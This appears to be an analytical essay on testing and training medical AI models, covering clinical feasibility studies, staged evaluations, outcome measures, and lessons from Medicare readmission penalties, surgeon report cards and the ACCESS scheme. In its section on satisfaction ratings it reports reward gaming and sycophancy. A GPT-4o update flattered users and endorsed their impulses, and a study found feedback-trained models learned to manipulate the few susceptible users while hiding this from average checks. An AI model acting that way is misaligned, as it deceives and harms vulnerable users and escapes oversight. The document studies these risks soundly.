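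Google has begun to test its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, *The Lancet*, October 2026) describes a study in a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

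None of the 98 conversations was stopped, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that stops are rare. If 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 98. Having physicians present was a sensible precaution, but it meant the study did not test AMIE alone. The study also had no comparison group, and a study of this design can't confirm the possibility raised in the title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

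The study was meant to find out whether a larger trial would be safe and practical, and it did. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces the next step, a randomised study with the American health care provider Included Health.

### Five tests, from cheap to expensive

Developers cannot run a large randomised trial of every new version, so they need cheaper tests that can reject a bad version early. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of evidence that range from tests on existing data, through silent use in a clinic, to a randomised comparison with ordinary care. For a rubric-trained model, two further tests belong between the tests on existing data and silent use.

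| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria | Whether the model learned more than its training checklist | Whether the criteria matter to patients |
| Blinded clinicians | Whether whole answers are better than the base model's | Whether users will understand and follow them |
| Real users with set cases | Whether people reach better decisions with the model | What they do when they are ill themselves |
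| Silent running | How the model handles real cases as they arrive | Whether its advice changes anyone's care |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Very rare harms, or the effect of a later version |

The first two tests can be run without patients, and a version that fails either should not advance to the third. In the third, researchers should randomly assign people to use the new model, the base model or their usual sources, and score the decision each person reaches. Participants should include people who write poorly or in a second language, since the model may help them least.

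In silent running, the model receives real cases, but nobody caring for the patient sees its output. Researchers later compare the output with what clinicians did and what happened to the patient. They should take cases consecutively, because hand-picked cases tend to be clearer than those in ordinary practice. They should also give the model only what was known at the time. If the model is meant to detect severe infection, for instance, its input must not show that a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

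Measuring dangerous errors still takes many cases, even with silent running. If 40 of 2,000 messages come from people who need care the same day and the model misses two of them, its estimated miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from under 1% to about 17%. The clinic should also decide beforehand who will check the output and how quickly, in case the model flags an emergency that the staff have missed.

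The randomised trial can assign patients to usual care, the base model or the rubric-trained model. Comparing the rubric-trained model with usual care shows a hospital whether the model is better than its present care. A developer can compare the two models to see whether rubric training made a difference for the better, but this will usually need more patients.

The supplier must not change the model during the trial. Even so, the model may have been replaced by the time the results appear, as GPT-4o had been when the Kenyan trial came out. Developers should therefore keep every version's results on all five tests. If the clinicians' preferences correctly predict the trial results for several versions, developers have some reason to rely on those preferences for small updates. If they don't, the preferences can't replace a trial.

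### Choosing an outcome for each use

A good main outcome matters to patients, happens often enough to measure, and can plausibly change because of the model's advice. The times in the table are suggestions, and suitable times will depend on the patients and the product.

| Use | Main outcome | When to measure it | Harm to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising people whether to seek care | Reaching the right kind of care in time | Within two weeks | Delayed care and needless emergency visits |
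| Supporting clinicians in primary care | Unresolved illness or unplanned hospital care | Two weeks to three months | Unnecessary tests and treatment |
| Helping manage high blood pressure | Blood pressure measured by independent staff | Six to twelve months | Dizziness and falls |
| Supporting people with depression | Symptoms, in people who have them at the start | Two to twelve months | Self-harm and delayed treatment |
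| Explaining test results | Whether patients understand and take the right next step | Within days | False reassurance |

Combining several events into one outcome means a trial records more failures and needs fewer patients, but the events may not be equally important. The Kenyan study counted both death and an inappropriate prescription as treatment failure. A trial should also report each event separately, because a fall in prescribing errors could otherwise hide a rise in emergencies.

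Death and lasting injury are too rare among two-month-olds with a fever to be a trial's main outcome. Whether a doctor examined the baby within four hours is easier to measure, and the medical case for prompt examination is strong. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of babies examined within that time would take about 290 families per group. Prompt examination is still a process measure, but it shows what the parents did after reading the answer, which a rubric score cannot show.

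## Whether to reward patient outcomes directly

If checklists can mislead, a developer could reward better health instead. This would remove the risk of leaving an important item off the list. Extra paragraphs would earn no reward unless they helped the patient, and a grader could not give credit for a recovery that never happened. In the earlier example of a doctor with ten hours to divide, a bonus for total health gives the doctor no reason to move away from spending five hours on each kind of care.

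Health systems have tried rewarding patient outcomes directly, with mixed results. Medicare's Premier program paid hospitals for survival after heart attacks and bypass surgery, but deaths fell no faster there than at other hospitals. Outcomes arrive late, depend partly on chance, and vary between patients for reasons other than their care. Whoever earns the reward also often has some control over which patients are counted.

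### Why outcomes make a difficult reward

A grader can mark an answer in seconds, but the Kenyan trial of AI Consult waited 14 days to find out whether treatment had failed. The medical training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, and each step used answers from the model as updated by the previous steps. Waiting 14 days for outcomes after every step would make such a run take eleven and a half years.

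Chance is an equally serious problem. Each of those steps used 512 answers. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, 512 patients will have about 10 failures, and a model that cuts the rate by a quarter will have about 8. Chance alone often moves the total by 3 in either direction, so one step would provide almost no evidence of the improvement. The noise averages out over a whole run, but the run would need about 150,000 real patients.

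GRPO also compares several answers to the same question, but a parent with a feverish baby can act on only one, so the other seven answers in the group have no outcome. A developer would need a method that learns from single answers by comparing each patient's result with the usual result for similar patients.

That comparison is called risk adjustment. Without it, a reward for keeping babies out of hospital would teach the model to stop sending them there, because babies who need urgent care are more likely to be admitted. A simple risk-adjusted reward is:

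reward = predicted chance of a bad outcome − actual result (1 if the bad outcome happened, 0 if not)

For a patient with a 10% predicted risk, the model gains 0.10 if the patient recovers and loses 0.90 if not. The average reward is zero when patients do as well as predicted. The prediction must use only facts recorded before the model answers. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by describing patients as sicker than they are. The predicted risks must also match how often the outcome happens, which McKinney and colleagues call calibration. They add that researchers should plan separate comparisons by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

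Risk adjustment can't correct for patients who are lost to follow-up. If the reward counts only patients who answer a follow-up message, the model scores higher whenever someone with a bad outcome doesn't reply.

### Penalties for readmission

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of discharge. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, at first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty started at 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care and later rose to 3%.

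*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) reports that the readmission rate for the penalised conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while the rate for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. But around the time the programme began, Medicare's billing system started to accept more diagnoses per patient. This made patients look sicker, so hospitals' risk-adjusted rates improved without any change in care. *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) attributes about half of the apparent fall in risk-adjusted rates to this billing change.

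Researchers still disagree about whether the penalties increased deaths. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2018) covers about 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015, divided into four periods: two before the law, one after its announcement and one after the penalties began. The table shows how many percentage points the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose from each period to the next.

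| Condition | Before the law | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

For heart failure, the last rise was 0.25 percentage points larger than the rise before the law. If the penalties caused that difference, they led to one extra death for every 400 patients discharged. Deaths after heart attacks, by contrast, fell slightly after the announcement.

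Most of the increase occurred among patients who died without returning to hospital. The penalty formula counts such a patient as a success, so a hospital improves its readmission rate if it discourages a dying patient from coming back, or treats them in the emergency department and sends them home.

The same study also contains evidence against harm. When Wadhera's team counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital, it found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions. Some patients may have died at home or in a hospice instead of in hospital. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014. But the rise began before the law, and its pace did not change significantly when the programme was announced or when the penalties started.

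Counting deaths from admission is the fairer test because earlier discharge can't distort it. The claim that the penalties caused deaths is therefore unproven, though the studies can't rule out a small harm. A payer could have avoided much of the dispute by rewarding the number of days patients spend alive and out of hospital, because a death reduces that number.

### Published death rates for surgeons

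New York began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery around 1990, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania soon followed. New York adjusted its figures for risk:

risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

Suppose the average death rate is 2%, and a surgeon has 6 deaths when 8 were expected given the patients' illnesses. The surgeon's adjusted rate is 1.5% (2% × 6/8). If the hospital records more of the patients' other illnesses and the expected number rises to 10, the adjusted rate falls to 1.2%, even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that New York hospitals recorded sharply more illnesses over time, and estimated that this explained 41% of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate.

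The numbers for each surgeon were also small. An average surgeon would expect 4 deaths in 200 operations but could easily have 1 or 8. Green and Wintfeld report that in one year nearly half the surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for evidence that surgeons avoided sicker patients. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after the two states published report cards on surgeons. They measured illness by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year, which surgeons could not alter by recording more diagnoses. After the report cards were published, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients.

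The team then measured results among everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A surgeon can't improve those results by turning people away. Publication had some benefit, because sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them. Overall, though, costs rose and health got worse, particularly for the sicker patients.

*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) reached a more favourable conclusion. Deaths among older bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and the team found no sign that older people had lost access to surgery. But the death rates cover only patients who had the operation, so patient selection could explain part of the difference. Dranove's design deals with selection better, though it measures only the first few years.

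A developer can copy that design by counting everyone who asked the model for help, including people it refused or referred elsewhere.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

The newest large test of paying for results, ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), started on 5 July 2026. It is a voluntary ten-year scheme for technology-supported care of long-term conditions. Payerchin (2026), in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*, reports that participants include online specialty practices, makers of wearable devices and app developers. They can choose how to achieve the results.

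The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the rules in *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. Each group of conditions, or track, has several required measures, and the table shows one measure per track.

| Track | Example of a target | Maximum payment in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions | Systolic blood pressure below 130, or at least 15 lower | $360 |
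| Diabetes, kidney disease and other advanced conditions | HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) below 7.5%, or at least 1 point lower, in diabetes | $420 |
| Muscle and joint pain | Back-related disability at least 8 points lower on a 100-point scale | $180 |
| Depression and anxiety | Depression score at least 5 points lower, for patients who start at 10 or more | $180 |

The first two tracks pay for intermediate outcomes, as the term is used for the QOF, and the other two pay for how patients say they feel and function. None of the four pays for fewer strokes or deaths. Scoring is all-or-none for each patient, and a missing or late report counts as a failure.

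Medicare pays 80% of each amount and the patient normally pays the rest. For a diabetic patient, Medicare's share is $336. CMS pays up to half of that in monthly instalments and withholds the other $168 until the year ends. An organisation can earn full payment if at least 50% of its patients succeed. That threshold applies to every organisation until the end of 2027, and CMS plans to raise it with each year of participation.

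The rules address some of the older schemes' problems. Someone who starts with a systolic pressure of 160 has to reach only 145, so an organisation has less reason to avoid people far from the ideal. Patients who quit or stop responding still count in the total, whereas the QOF let practices exclude patients who ignored three invitations. Only patients who move out of the area or lose eligibility drop out of the calculation.

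One remaining weakness is that a patient whose reading starts at 132 needs it to fall by only three points, which is well within the ordinary variation between two readings. If this patient's other measures are already on target, they qualify for the same first-year payment as someone much sicker. Organisations therefore have a reason to look for people just above the limit. Another weakness is that people tend to join when their readings are unusually high, and those readings would often fall without treatment.

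Organisations can also submit final results up to 90 days before the end of the year in the first two tracks, and up to 180 days before in the others. A later decline doesn't cancel an early success. This gives an organisation several chances to record a good reading, much as repeated measurement did under the QOF. CMS collects quarterly readings for auditing, which could expose selective reporting.

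By September 2026, CMS had accepted 160 organisations for the launch, and private insurers covering 165 million people had promised to adopt similar payment methods, according to Payerchin. Medicare patients were receiving letters about the scheme in late November, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). Tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use and tobacco will follow in spring 2027, according to Vaidya's *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (2026).

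No final results can exist yet, because the reporting windows open in January 2027 at the earliest for pain and mental health, and in April for the other two tracks. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says the scheme tests whether this kind of payment improves health and patient choice and lowers costs. Because organisations and patients both volunteer, the share of patients who meet their targets won't show whether the payment works without a good comparison group. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* calls patients' engagement with the technology a critical test.

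### Training on what happened to patients

Researchers have trained treatment programs on recorded patient outcomes, though the best-known example is not a language model. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a program on the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the program chose one of 25 combinations of doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It was rewarded if the patient was alive after 90 days and penalized if not. In records from other hospitals, the death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended.

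Using old records avoids the delay but makes it harder to account for differences between patients. Doctors may have departed from the recommended doses mainly in patients who were already deteriorating. Few records will also closely match a new policy. If doctors matched the policy's choice half the time at each of ten decisions, one history in 1,024 would match throughout, or about 17 of the 17,000.

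*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of this danger. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They survived more often because the hospital treated them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. A program that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would endanger patients with asthma, who most needed hospital care.

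Live training avoids this problem if the program varies its choices at random. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, with a program that chose text messages for people with diabetes and learned from electronic pill bottles which kinds of message worked for whom. In a randomised trial with 60 participants, adherence was 13.6 points higher with the program (interval 1.7 to 27.1). The comparison group received no messages, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning and how much from reminders. Taking tablets is also only a step towards better health, but such a small system could learn from it because it happens daily and a device records it.

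None of the rubric-trained models described earlier took its reward from patients' later health.

### Satisfaction and return visits

Chatbot developers can get a faster signal from users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the changes had weakened the main reward signal that had limited this behaviour.

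Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of them in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise those users and encourage harmful behaviour in them. The models treated everyone else properly, so a check on average users would have missed the problem.

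Patient satisfaction is a doubtful guide to health even without manipulation. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed about 52,000 American adults and found that the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied, after adjustment for health and other differences. A developer therefore can't assume that satisfaction and health rise together. The study doesn't show that pleasing patients raises their risk of death, because being ill may bring people closer to their doctors.

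Penalizing return visits creates a different problem, because some return visits are necessary. A good answer about a feverish baby tells the parent when to seek help again. If each return visit lowers the reward, the model can increase its reward by leaving out that advice. Its reward is also higher when a dissatisfied parent goes to another clinic instead of returning.

### Choosing among three designs

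A developer can train on a checklist and use outcomes only to test the result, train on risk-adjusted outcomes, or combine the two.

| Design | Suitable uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist reward, outcome checks | Urgent advice, diagnosis, support for clinicians | Neglect can persist until a trial finds it |
| Risk-adjusted outcome reward | Reminders and other low-risk choices with quick, objective results | Needs many patients and random variation |
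| Mixture | Long-term support for blood pressure, pain or depression | Good outcomes may outweigh dangerous errors |

For most medical advice, the evidence favours rewarding checklist compliance and using patient outcomes as a check. Serious harm is too rare for a model to learn from directly, and no developer should let a model discover by trial and error that babies with a fever need a doctor. A developer can still use outcomes to choose between two finished versions by randomly assigning users to them. This requires one large comparison instead of 300 small ones, and the model can't exploit the outcome measure during training.

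Rewarding patient outcomes directly makes sense when results arrive within days, someone other than the developer records them, and a poor choice does little harm. The pill-bottle trial met most of these conditions. Its result is encouraging but too small to justify using the same method for treatment decisions.

The case for a mixture rests mainly on reasoning, since ACCESS has no results and GPT-4o showed that adding a second signal can weaken the first. For a chatbot that supports people with depression, the reward could depend on the change in symptoms after four weeks, adjusted for their initial severity. A veto would apply to any conversation in which the model mishandled talk of suicide, however much the person's symptom score improved. The calculation would include people who stopped replying, as it does in ACCESS, and independent staff would try to reach them.
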